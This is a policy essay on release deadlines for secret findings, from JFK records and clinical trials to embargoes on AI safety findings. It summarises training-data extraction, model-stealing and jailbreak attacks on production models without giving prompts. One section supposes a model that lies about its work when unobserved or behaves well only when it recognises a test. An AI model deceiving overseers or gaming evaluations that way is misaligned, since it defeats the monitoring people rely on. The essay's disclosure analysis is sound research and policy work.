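In January 2025 President Trump ordered the release of the remaining records on John F. Kennedy's assassination, and the National Archives began posting them in March. *Federal Declassification Push*, published by Casepoint, a company that sells document-review software, counts more than 400,000 pages released in under five months, including records about Robert Kennedy and Martin Luther King. The first batch exposed the Social Security numbers of living people. After more than seven years of extensions, the government still had not removed these numbers, which had no bearing on the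 assassination and could be used for identity theft.

The law was at least partly successful, since most of the collection became public within a few years. This was probably due more to the independent board than to the 25-year deadline. By the time the deadline arrived, the board had been gone for almost two decades, and the decision was up to the president, who heads the same executive branch that wanted the secrecy.

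### Secret software flaws and yearly review

American intelligence agencies find software flaws and sometimes keep them secret to spy on people who use the software. The government decides whether to tell the vendor through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure unless there is a demonstrable, overriding interest in using the flaw.

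An agency that finds a new software flaw submits it to a board of officials from several departments, who weigh its value for intelligence against the danger to the software's users. If they decide to keep it secret, they reconsider the decision each year until the flaw is disclosed, becomes public or no longer matters. The government has no deadline for disclosure, so a flaw can stay secret indefinitely if officials find it useful enough at each review. Some flaws never enter the process, for instance because a company or foreign government supplied them under an agreement that restricts disclosure.

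Long secrecy has contributed to harm at least once. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before hackers stole the code for exploiting it. After the agency warned Microsoft, the company released a patch in March 2017, but the WannaCry attack that May still used the flaw to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Yearly review under the 2017 charter might have led to an earlier warning, but the charter would not have guaranteed one.

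The charter also promised annual statistics on how many flaws the government kept secret and how many it disclosed, Dark Reading reported at the time in *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*. Congress later required a yearly report whose unclassified part must give only the number of flaws disclosed and the number of those that vendors are known to have patched, according to the text on congress.wiki.

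The first such figures to become public covered fiscal 2023. Senator Ron Wyden published them around the end of the Biden administration, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists 39 disclosed flaws, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years. The office did not know how many vendors had patched the flaws.

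Those ten flaws are decent evidence that repeated review can change a decision. We can't tell how often it does, because the number of flaws still withheld is secret. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own review, but it gave no totals and didn't say how long it had used the flaws before disclosing them.

### Clinical trial results

A company that tests a drug may prefer not to publicise a trial in which the drug failed. If doctors see only the successful trials, they will think the drug works better than it does. A 2007 US law therefore requires sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A more detailed rule took effect in January 2017.

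Clinical trial results are due one year after the primary completion date, which is normally the day researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome. The law allows a limited delay for commercial reasons if the sponsor certifies that regulators have not yet approved the product, or that the sponsor is seeking approval for a new use. Results are then due soon after a decision on approval, and normally no more than two years after the certification. A sponsor can also request an extension for good cause.

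In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (*The Lancet*, 2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre measured how often sponsors met the reporting deadline. They downloaded the register's records every month from March 2018 to September 2019 and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of them (41%) on time and 964 late, while 1,523 (36%) had no results at all. Some of these had only recently become due, so later reports would have reduced that share.

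The median time from trial completion to reporting was 424 days, 59 days beyond the legal limit. Many sponsors therefore reported their results weeks or months late instead of withholding them. A delay matters less to a patient than never reporting, but this is still a poor record, since the law gave sponsors a year to report.

In *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, Anderson and colleagues (2015) looked at an earlier group of trials, which ended between 2008 and 2012, and found that sponsors reported only 13% within a year. The two studies selected trials differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest real improvement. The 2017 rule may have helped by making the duty clearer, and DeVito and Goldacre's group also runs a public website that names sponsors with overdue trials. However, DeVito and colleagues saw no further improvement after July 2018.

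Commercial motives explain less of the failure to report trial results than one might expect. The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for industry sponsors as for universities, hospitals and other non-government sponsors. Sponsors with many trials also did much better than those with few. A large drug company has staff whose job is to meet regulatory deadlines, while a university researcher may have moved to another project or employer. Some missing results are probably embarrassing, but many seem to be missing because nobody made time to submit them.

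Government funding has not ensured that trial results are reported on time. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (2022) examined 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 and 2020 and found that results for about half were late or missing. The NIH can withhold money from researchers who don't report, but the inspector general found that the NIH had continued to fund new work by some of them.

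The law also allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to seek fines of up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 a day if the sponsor hasn't complied 30 days after a formal notice. Both amounts are before adjustments for inflation. A sponsor that ignored a notice for a year could owe about $3.4 million. The FDA sent its first formal notice to the drug company Acceleron Pharma in April 2021, more than four years after the detailed rule took effect. The agency had previously sent more than 40 warning letters. By the end of 2024, it had not fined anyone under this provision.

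A small drug company would take a $3.4 million fine seriously. But a sponsor deciding whether to spend a week preparing overdue results will also consider how likely a fine is, and the FDA's record suggests that it is unlikely.

### What makes a deadline bind

Forced release works much better when secrecy ends unless someone acts to extend it. Under the classification order, an agency that does nothing eventually loses its secret, but a trial sponsor can keep its results secret by doing nothing, because the register can't publish data it has never received. Default release therefore requires someone other than the party that prefers secrecy to hold a copy. The Kennedy law provided for this by moving the records to the Archives decades before the final deadline.

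Someone outside the interested party should also decide on extensions. Full independence may not be essential, since the appeals panel is made up of officials from the national security agencies and still regularly overrules those agencies. Capacity matters at least as much as independence. The Kennedy board processed about 60,000 records in roughly four years, with its own staff and a law that presumed release. The panel decided on 33 documents in fiscal 2024. The comparison is unfair to the panel, which handles every subject and has few resources, but a fair reviewer is little help to people waiting for a decision if its backlog would take 50 years to clear.

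Public reasons for an extension are useful if they are specific. The reason given in the Kennedy memoranda, that some releases might harm intelligence or foreign relations, was too general for anyone to test. A reason attached to each record, with a new date or event, would at least let outsiders notice when the stated danger had passed. Under the classification order, an agency requesting an exemption must provide roughly this, but to the panel and not to the public. None of these cases isolates the effect of publishing better reasons, so the argument for publishing them rests more on common sense than on measurement.

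The evidence on penalties is also incomplete, because these systems have barely used them. The trial figures show that reports can be widely late even when the rules allow a large fine, but not how much imposing a few fines would help. A fine would have more effect on a company hiding a bad result than on a hospital with nobody to write the report. Funding may work better for staff shortages. The Knight Institute's article proposes that each agency spend an amount equal to 10% of its classification costs on declassification. Unredacted puts the government's spending on security classification in fiscal 2017 at $18.39 billion, so the proposal would have provided about $1.8 billion for declassification that year.

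## Which AI findings become safe to publish, and when

A release deadline makes most sense when a finding becomes less dangerous while it is secret. The developer may repair the flaw it describes, retire the model, or stop caring whether rivals learn an old fact. But a recipe for a weapon may be just as dangerous in ten years, and some findings were never dangerous to publish. A single deadline for all findings would be too short for some and needlessly long for others.

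The table suggests a rule for each kind of finding. A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, which some developers let anyone download.

| Finding | Danger of publishing it | What ends the danger | Release rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard flaw in a hosted model | Attackers get a working jailbreak | A repair that also stops variants, or the model's retirement | Conclusion on a fixed date, dangerous wording after the repair or retirement |
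| The same flaw in downloadable weights | Attackers can use it on every existing copy | Nothing the developer can do | Fixed date, after a warning to organisations that run the model |
| Headline capability result | Attackers learn which model to try | Usually there is little danger to end | The model's release or a short fixed date, with rare exceptions |
| Detailed biological or chemical material | Someone gets help making a weapon | Possibly nothing | Conclusion on a fixed date, regular outside review of the detail |
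| Deceptive or other unwanted behaviour | Mostly embarrassment, though some details could help people evade monitoring | Repair of the monitoring | Short fixed date, monitoring gaps after repair |
| Private test questions | Developers may train on them | The evaluator retires the test | Retirement of the test, with a maximum period |
| Facts that would help competitors | Rivals catch up faster | Age | Fixed date, probably in years |

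### Early embargoes on attacks against hosted models

Researchers were already using software-style embargoes for language models in 2023. That July, Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when given an unusual prompt. His team realised on 31 July that the model was reproducing text from its training data, and sent OpenAI a draft paper on 30 August. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report recovering more than ten thousand training examples for about $200. One output contained a real email address and phone number.

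The team published on 28 November, exactly 90 days after reporting the finding to OpenAI. By then OpenAI had begun to filter out the prompts that triggered the behaviour, and the team judged the finding safe to share. Secrecy had offered limited protection, because several other people had independently found the same trick in early August, before OpenAI received the report, although they didn't realise that the output was training data.

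A second team, with several of the same members, found a way to work out part of a model's internal structure by sending it ordinary queries. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. They got OpenAI's permission before the attack and deleted the stolen data afterwards.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes an attack that recovers one layer of a model. The team notified every service it knew to be vulnerable in December 2023, and published in March 2024. Google changed its service after the 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI did so on 3 March, according to the team's blog post of the same name. Both changes made the attack much more expensive, but not impossible. That was probably good enough, since learning one layer of a model had no obvious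 practical use. Raising the price would not be enough for a jailbreak that helps with chemical weapons, because an attacker might gladly pay ten times as much.

Both teams had a date, a cooperative developer and a flaw with limited consequences. OpenAI was less cooperative in December 2023, when the flaw-buying programme ZDI reported a way to make ChatGPT describe people in pictures against its policy. OpenAI replied on 5 December that its bounty programme didn't cover this type of flaw, but that it would pass the report to the right team. ZDI published eight days later. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI ChatGPT Improper Input Validation Model Policy Bypass Vulnerability* (2023) describes the flaw's effect without giving the wording that triggered it. Readers could therefore learn that the safeguard had failed, but attackers still had to find the wording themselves.

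### Why a blocked example does not prove a repair

In January 2024, engineers at Dropbox, a file-storage company that uses OpenAI's models, found that variants of the prompts could still extract training data despite OpenAI's first filter. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) showed that this also worked on GPT-4, a more capable model that the original paper had not tested for the flaw. The engineers reported the problem on 24 January, and by 29 January OpenAI had updated its filter to block the variants.

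| Attack | Reported to the developer | Change by the developer | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | 30 August 2023 | OpenAI had a filter by publication | 28 November 2023, after 90 days |
| Carlini and colleagues | December 2023 | Google after 90 days, OpenAI on 3 March 2024 | March 2024 |
| Breitenbach and Wood | 24 January 2024 | OpenAI by 29 January | 19 March 2024, after 55 days |

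Nasr and colleagues had predicted this sort of trouble. Their blog post, *extracting training data from chatgpt*, distinguishes an exploit, which is a particular attack, from the vulnerability that makes it possible. Here the vulnerability was that the model had memorised a lot of its training data and could stop behaving like a chat assistant. A filter that recognises one kind of prompt fixes neither problem, much like the incomplete software patches that Project Zero has seen.

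An evaluator should therefore test a repair with variants that the developer has not seen, though even this test can miss a weakness. If an evaluator tries 100 new variants and none works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who tries 100 variants has about a 95% chance that at least one will succeed. If the evaluator tries 1,000 variants without success, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which would give the same attacker about a 26% chance. These figures assume that the attacker draws variants from the same pool as the evaluator, and a skilled attacker may do better.

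"Fixed" has to mean something like "an independent tester tried a set number of variants and fewer than a set number worked". The developer and the evaluator should agree on both numbers before testing, because afterwards each will know which numbers give the answer they want.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its reward programme and thinks they are slow to fix. Its *How we're securing the AI frontier* says that fixing them requires "long-term, model-wide safety training". If every fix required that, a jailbreak would often still work when a 90-day deadline passed.

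Barton-Cooper and Gleave counter that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. OpenAI's five-day response to Dropbox gives this some support, although that case involved leaked training data, not weapons.

The two sides may have different repairs in mind. A developer can change a filter around the model in days, while training the model itself to refuse reliably takes longer and may never fully succeed. A good filter is enough to permit publication if it stops the jailbreak and its close variants. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in two of four frontier models. The research combined simple techniques that were already public. A developer that blocks one class of jailbreak may therefore still have many left,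 so a release rule should depend only on whether the reported flaw is closed, since nobody could say when the model as a whole was safe.

For a dangerous jailbreak in a hosted model, the best rule is probably to publish the conclusion on a fixed date and the prompt's wording after someone independent has checked the fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly propose that non-disclosure agreements could cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but that researchers could describe their work at a high level after a fix or a set period.

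The wording of a jailbreak doesn't have to stay secret forever, even if the developer never fixes the flaw. Once the developer shuts down a hosted model, nobody can attack it, so the evaluator would only have to check that the jailbreak doesn't work on the models still in service. If the worst result of a flaw is some leaked text, the simpler software rule of publishing everything on day 90 seems fine.

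### Flaws that work on several companies' models

Companies train their models on overlapping public text, use similar designs, and teach the models to refuse harmful requests in similar ways. This probably explains why the models often share weaknesses. An attacker who finds wording that confuses one model can try it on the others in a few minutes.

Finders can easily underestimate how many systems a flaw affects. Nasr and colleagues believed their attack on ChatGPT worked on none of the other production models they had tested. Breitenbach and Wood later found that their version of the attack also worked on models from other companies, including some with downloadable weights. Carlini and colleagues were more cautious and notified several unaffected services, because a variant of their attack might work on them.

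When several companies share a flaw, release on mitigation is safe only after the last company has fixed it, so the slowest company determines when the public hears about all of them. Splitting the finding helps here too, because the finder can publish the conclusion about each company on the same date and hold back the wording until the last serious exposure ends.

Someone also has to tell all of the companies, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave, like Longpre and Appel, want an independent body to do it. Their version would notify the companies and the relevant governments under a single limited embargo, and would later publish how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each model's developer took to fix them. Parts of this system already exist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged for its members to share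 information about flaws. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

When a developer repairs a hosted model, every user gets the repaired version with their next request. Downloaded weights are files on other people's computers, so the developer can publish a better version but can't delete the old files or make anyone replace them. A person who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old version. The developer's filters don't help either, because they run on the developer's servers, and whoever runs the downloaded model decides whether to use any filters.

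If release had to wait for mitigation, the finding would therefore never be published, however conscientious the developer was. Of the usual rules, only a fixed date leads to publication. The embargo is still useful because it gives companies and public bodies that run the model time to add their own protections. Breitenbach and Wood point out that organisations hosting a model have to do this work themselves. But the developer may not know who they are, and warning thousands of unknown users is close to publishing the finding.

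In 2020 a team extracted personal information, including one person's full name, address and phone number, from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had already put online. The team told OpenAI, but OpenAI could not have fixed the copies that people already had. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) argues that the benefits of publicising such attacks outweigh the harm, and notes that the training data came from the public internet.

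That argument is weaker for a model that can give serious help with a weapon. But publishing a jailbreak for such a model may add less danger than it would for a hosted one, because someone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing and doesn't need a jailbreak. The model's dangerous knowledge is more worrying, and the developer can do most about it before releasing the weights. An evaluator testing a model whose weights are about to become public should therefore report before the release, rather than ninety days after it.

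### Publishing the conclusion and withholding the detail

The best-developed scheme for dividing a finding into parts is *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' own industry group. It sorts information from biological safety tests of AI into three tiers by who may see it.

| Who may see it | Examples of what they may see |
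|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, overall accuracy, level of risk, limits of the study |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | The full account of how an attack might happen, detailed methods and analysis |
| Those directly responsible, such as the developer and sometimes security agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test questions |

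Suppose an evaluator finds that a jailbreak gets a model to answer 83 of 100 dangerous biology questions. Under the general scheme, the public could learn the score, the kind of test, the evaluator's overall judgement of risk and one sample question with the name of the virus removed. Other developers and trusted researchers could see how the evaluator built and graded the test. Only the model's developer and perhaps a government agency would see the jailbreak.

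That is a sensible division, and the public part would be enough to embarrass a developer that had claimed its safeguards were strong. But the Forum allows the tier to change depending on the result. It warns that a headline alone can be too sensitive if it confirms a particular new biological threat or a vulnerability that attackers could exploit. Even without instructions, attackers could learn from a headline that a project is possible, and so may be worth the effort, or which model has the weakest safeguards, and so where to start.

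The exception covers the most important case here, a score of 83 with a jailbreak. That score reveals an exploitable vulnerability, so the evaluator might have to withhold the headline result as well as the method. The Forum's scheme restricts even a statement that an unnamed model has a weakness to trusted networks. The public could then receive full reports on models that passed but nothing on a model that failed.

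The Forum's advice on timing is also mixed. It recommends release on mitigation, keeping a finding out of public reports until someone has fixed the vulnerability. Elsewhere it suggests sharing a specific vulnerability more widely after a patch or a preset time, such as 12 months. The second approach includes a time limit, but it permits wider sharing without requiring it, and "more widely" need not mean publicly. The brief came from discussions among member companies and describes itself as preliminary.

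Other researchers have published more. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four models on weapons-related chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger the safeguards, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 70% to 75% of the original questions right and complied with about half of the dangerous requests. The other three models complied with fewer than 15%.

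Attackers could learn from this result that GPT-4o was a better choice than its rivals. But GPT-4o was already on the market, and anyone could have learned roughly the same thing by questioning it. Customers, regulators and OpenAI's competitors had more use for a careful comparison than attackers did. The Forum says that evaluators should generally name a model that is already publicly available, since outside experts may then help with the problem. However, its warning about serious biological vulnerabilities is a reason not to name the model.

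Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report tests from both before and after they add safeguards. The earlier tests show what could happen if the safeguards fail, and the later ones show how well the safeguards work. At a minimum, they want developers to disclose whether a model has crossed a danger threshold that the developer set in advance. That disclosure would be a good default for the main result of almost any capability finding, because it gives attackers very little and a developer can't easily make it sound better than it is.

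A rule still needs an exception for the rare headline that would point to a new way of causing mass harm. To stop the exception from covering every bad result, someone other than the developer should approve it, and it should expire unless that person renews it.

### The H5N1 papers and dangers with no patch

Influenza researchers tried and failed to split a finding in 2011. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier's group sent its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's sent its paper to *Nature*.

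In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but not the details needed to repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a good reason to see the details would get them privately.

The difficulty was deciding who those people were. Vaccine researchers and countries with H5N1 outbreaks had an obvious claim to the details, but no system existed to check applicants or stop them from passing the details on. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set one up quickly enough, and preferred full publication after a delay.

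The board reviewed revised versions of both papers in late March and changed its advice. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's on 2 May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, about four and six months after the board's original recommendation.

The danger remained after those months, but the board now judged it to be smaller, partly because the revised papers showed more clearly that the altered viruses were less deadly to ferrets than many people had feared. The board also gave more weight to the benefits of publishing, since officials who monitor bird flu could watch for the same mutations in nature. A deadline of 90 or 180 days would have forced a decision, but the wait alone would not have made it any safer.

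An AI developer and an evaluator should choose the trusted recipients before they have any findings to send. They could name a few government agencies and biosecurity experts in their contract. If they wait until they have a frightening transcript, they will probably face the same argument about who may read it, with less time to settle it.

The case for eventually publishing the details is also weaker for AI than it was for H5N1. The flu papers contained new science that other researchers could use. If a jailbroken model explains how to make a known chemical weapon, the explanation has little value to anyone except an attacker. The public needs to know that the model gave this help and that a qualified person outside the company checked that it was accurate and serious, but doesn't need the instructions themselves.

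Such a recipe should have no automatic release date. This means withholding it indefinitely, but the public loses little if the conclusion and the expert's confirmation are published on time. An outside reviewer could reconsider the detail every few years to check whether a vaccine or some other protection has made it harmless, or whether cheaper equipment has made it more dangerous.

### Deceptive and other unwanted behaviour

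Suppose an evaluator finds that a model lies about its work when it expects nobody to check. This might be the most important finding in the evaluation, but attackers would have little use for it. Those with a reason to keep it quiet would mainly be the developer's own staff.

Some supporting details can be sensitive. If the evaluator learned exactly which actions the developer's monitoring misses, an attacker inside the company could use that information, and so might a future model trained on the published report. Those details should stay unpublished until the developer has fixed the monitoring. The test scenario may also need protection, because a later model that saw it in training might recognise the test and behave well only during it.

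Publication of the conclusion should not wait for a repair, because it is very hard to establish that a repair has worked. When Nasr and colleagues first applied standard tests to ChatGPT, it seemed to have memorised almost nothing. Its training as a chat assistant had hidden the problem, and with the right prompt it produced training data about 150 times more often than it otherwise did. In their blog post, they worry that testers can't easily distinguish a safe model from one that only appears safe.

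Mitigation is especially hard to confirm when the finding is that a model deceives. If a developer retrains the model and finds no more lies in the evaluator's tests, the model may have stopped lying, or its lies may have become harder to catch. A careful developer could sincerely say for years that it was still checking, and if release waits for mitigation, the finding would stay secret all that time.

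A short fixed deadline avoids this. Thirty days would usually let the developer check the evidence, correct mistakes and write a response. If the developer has a promising repair by then, it can describe the repair in the response, and readers can judge how convincing it is.

### Test questions and commercial facts

Evaluators have much less reason to keep test questions secret once they stop using them. Publishing the questions lets outsiders check whether they were fair and whether the grader marked the answers correctly. Questions that contain dangerous biology are an exception, since an attacker may still learn something from them.

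Here the evaluator controls the event that triggers release, and it has reasons to delay. Good questions are expensive to write, and publishing them may reveal embarrassing mistakes. An evaluator could keep a test nominally in use for a decade. A maximum period of perhaps two or three years would prevent that, and the evaluator could publish a small random sample earlier to give people some idea of the quality. The Forum's scheme includes a sample question in the public report but sets no date for releasing the rest of a private set.

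Commercial facts also lose their value with age. For example, an attack by Carlini and colleagues revealed the widths of five OpenAI models. Width is a measure of internal size that often indicates how large the whole model is. The team published three of the widths: 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. OpenAI had never confirmed these numbers, but it had retired the models from general use, and the team judged that disclosure could do no harm. The other two models were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was still in service. OpenAI confirmed their widths to the team but asked it not to publish them.

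Readers therefore learned, with OpenAI's confirmation, that the attack worked on all five models, while OpenAI kept secret the two numbers that its rivals might have wanted. The team did not need those numbers to prove its point. It could have agreed to publish them when OpenAI retired the other two models, using the same reasoning as for the first three, but it described no such arrangement.

A model's retirement is a convenient trigger for publishing facts about that model alone. It works less well for a training method, which a developer may use in one model after another for years. It also gives the developer some reason to keep an old model nominally available. A calendar date would be simpler for the forecasts and research data that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment, and it would let outsiders check whether the forecasts had been right. If a powerful training method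 were still worth hiding on that date, the developer could ask an outside reviewer for more time for that item alone.

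## How to prove that an unpublished finding exists

The British committee could ask Anthropic for METR's redacted evidence because METR had said publicly that the evidence existed. A release deadline also depends on people knowing about the finding in advance, since nobody will complain that it did not appear on 30 May unless they knew it was due that day.

When Project Zero finds a software flaw, it names the affected product and the date on which the details are due. When Anthropic finds one, it publishes a code that reveals nothing at first but later lets readers check that nobody has changed the report.

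### Project Zero's public list

Since 29 July 2025, Project Zero has announced each new report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. The notice lists the vendor or open-source project, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires.

The main aim was to help companies that build products from other companies' parts. A chip maker may fix a driver, but a phone is safe only after the phone maker adds the fix to its own software and the owner installs it. Willis hoped that early notice would prompt phone makers and similar companies to ask for the fix. The public could also track how long a fix took to reach a user's device.

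The list hasn't achieved much on that last point. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero (2026) listed 57 reports from that year that vendors had fixed or otherwise closed. For 46 of them, it listed "unknown" as the date when the first known user's device was protected. The list works much better as a record of what is due. It showed 44 pending reports, nearly all with a specific deadline date, and six more that had passed their deadline without a fix.

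Five of those six concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products. *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025) points out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. Listing Google's missed deadlines beside everyone else's doesn't remove that conflict of interest, but it makes favouritism easier to spot. Schneier liked the extra pressure on vendors but worried that notices with no indication of severity could cause unnecessary panic.

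A more serious objection is that a notice draws attackers to the product. Willis replied that before the deadline, Project Zero would release nothing that would materially help anyone find the flaw. In its published answers, Project Zero argues that all complex software has flaws, so an attacker learns nothing useful from hearing that somebody has reported one in, say, Android's media server.

That argument is convincing for one notice about a large product, but less so for a cluster of notices. Of the 44 pending reports, 25 named Apple's image codecs, the code that reads and writes picture files. An attacker could reasonably conclude that this code was a good place to look for flaws. The hint is also more useful to an attacker than it was in 2025 if, as Silvanovich argues, language models have made it quicker to find a flaw once you start looking.

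For AI findings, the strength of the objection that a notice could help attackers depends on how much the notice reveals. Attackers already assume that popular models have jailbreaks, so they would learn very little from a notice that an evaluator had reported another. A notice that read "Biological weapons finding pending" would be a stronger hint. The evaluator could leave out the subject and publish only the names of the developer and model, the report date and the due date, though customers might then imagine something worse than the truth.

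The public still wouldn't know what the finding was. If the developer persuaded the evaluator to soften the report between 1 March and 30 May, the softened version would appear on the promised date and readers would have no reason to suspect it had been changed.

### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. SHA-3-512, the function Anthropic uses, produces a 512-bit code, usually written as 128 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different code.

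To make a hash commitment, the evaluator publishes the report's hash on 1 March and keeps the report private. On 30 May it publishes the report, and anyone can then hash it and check whether the result matches the hash from March. Security researchers did this informally long before Project Zero's list. A commenter on Hacker News describes the classic version, in which a researcher announces a serious flaw in a product and includes the hash of the private write-up.

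A commitment must be hiding and binding. It is hiding if people who see only the code can't work out the content, and binding if the person who published the code can't later match it to different content.

To defeat binding, a dishonest evaluator would prepare a harsh report and a mild one with the same hash, then decide later which to publish. With a sound 512-bit hash function, the best general method of finding such a pair needs about 2^256 attempts. A machine making 10^18 attempts a second would take roughly 10^59 seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Binding is therefore not a practical concern unless someone discovers a weakness in the function.

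Hiding is much easier to get wrong. Suppose the evaluator commits to one line, "threshold crossed: yes". A journalist who guesses the format can learn the answer without reversing the hash function, by hashing both that line and "threshold crossed: no" and checking which result matches the published code.

The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long secret random number, r, before hashing:

code = SHA-3-512("threshold crossed: yes" + r).

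The journalist now has to guess r as well. On 30 May the evaluator publishes the line and r, and readers hash the two together. The evaluator can't then switch the answer to "no", because it would need a different r that happened to produce the same code.

| What the evaluator hashes | Possibilities a reader would have to try |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 2 |
| The answer and a secret four-digit number | 20,000 |
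| The answer and a secret random 256-bit number | About 2 × 10^77 |

A laptop can try 20,000 possibilities in well under a second, so the number r has to be long. It also has to be new for each finding, because if the evaluator reused r, opening one commitment would let readers guess the other. A post on the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist describes the same method for committing to a short pseudonym. It advises keeping three copies of the original input, which is sensible because an evaluator that lost r could never open its commitment.

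An evaluator that plans to publish in stages needs more than one commitment. If a single hash covers the headline, the method and the wording of the jailbreak, nobody can check the headline until the jailbreak is public too. With a separate hash and random number for each part, the evaluator could reveal the headline and method on 30 May and the jailbreak after a fix.

### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

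Anthropic uses hash commitments for flaws that its Claude models find in other people's open-source software. Its ledger of these commitments had 1,611 entries when it appeared in May 2026 and 7,349 on 2 November. Readers learn more about each flaw as it moves towards publication.

| Stage | What readers can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and a commitment date |
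| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, project, type of flaw and hashed file |

Anthropic (2026) explains what goes into each hashed file. It contains:

- the flaw's identifier, title and type
- the project, the exact version of the code and the flaw's location in it
- the times when Anthropic discovered the flaw and created the record
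- severity ratings from Claude and from an outside security firm
- a description, technical details and steps for reproducing the flaw
- a hash of the program that demonstrates the flaw

Anthropic enters "null" in any field it doesn't know. Because the file contains only a hash of the demonstration program, Anthropic can publish everything readers need to check the commitment without releasing a ready-made attack. An evaluator could likewise publish only a hash of a jailbreak's wording.

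Anthropic doesn't list a random number among the fields. This probably matters little for a long technical report, since nobody is likely to guess every word. It would matter more for AI findings in a standard form, where someone might only have to guess a score or a yes-or-no answer.

To check an entry, a reader downloads the file from the flaw's page, computes its SHA-3-512 hash and compares the result with the ledger. Anthropic sorts the fields and removes the spaces between them, because one stray space would change the hash.

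A matching hash shows that the file is the one Anthropic hashed, but not when Anthropic hashed it. In May, Anthropic wrote that the hashes could be used to prove that a finding existed and what its commitment date was. By November, it was warning that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed the hash. Readers who want independent evidence of the date need a copy of the ledger that somebody saved at the time.

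An outside timestamp would be better. *Chronometry*, by the security researcher ant4g0nist, describes a public log where people who find flaws can register a fingerprint of a report before submitting it. The log signs and dates the fingerprints and combines them in a tree of hashes. If the operator altered an old entry, the hash at the top of the tree would change, and anyone who had kept the earlier value would notice.

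### Withdrawn entries and outside criticism

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a breakdown of the November ledger by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for using its most capable models to find flaws in important software.

| Status on 2 November 2026 | Entries |
|---|---|
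| Reported to the maintainer but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to the maintainer | 193 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Duplicates and withdrawals make up 28% of the ledger. Anthropic never removes a hash, but it withdraws an entry if, for example, it retracts the finding or learns that the flaw was already known. It also withdraws an entry when it edits the details, because the edited file has a new hash and needs a new entry. If Anthropic had already revealed the finding, the entry keeps its identifier and gains a date and, where Anthropic recorded one, a reason. Otherwise, readers see only the hash and commitment date, struck through. They also see only a hash and commitment date when Anthropic marks an unrevealed finding as a duplicate, so they can't check which entry it duplicates.

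Withdrawing entries is fairly harmless in a ledger of other people's software flaws, which Anthropic has little reason to bury. In a developer's ledger of findings about its own models, marking an entry "withdrawn" would be the obvious way to hide it. An evaluator could also commit to both "threshold crossed: yes" and "threshold crossed: no", wait to see which answer was more convenient, and withdraw the other. The simplest safeguard is to open every entry on its original date, including the withdrawn ones, and to have an outsider read any that are too dangerous to open.

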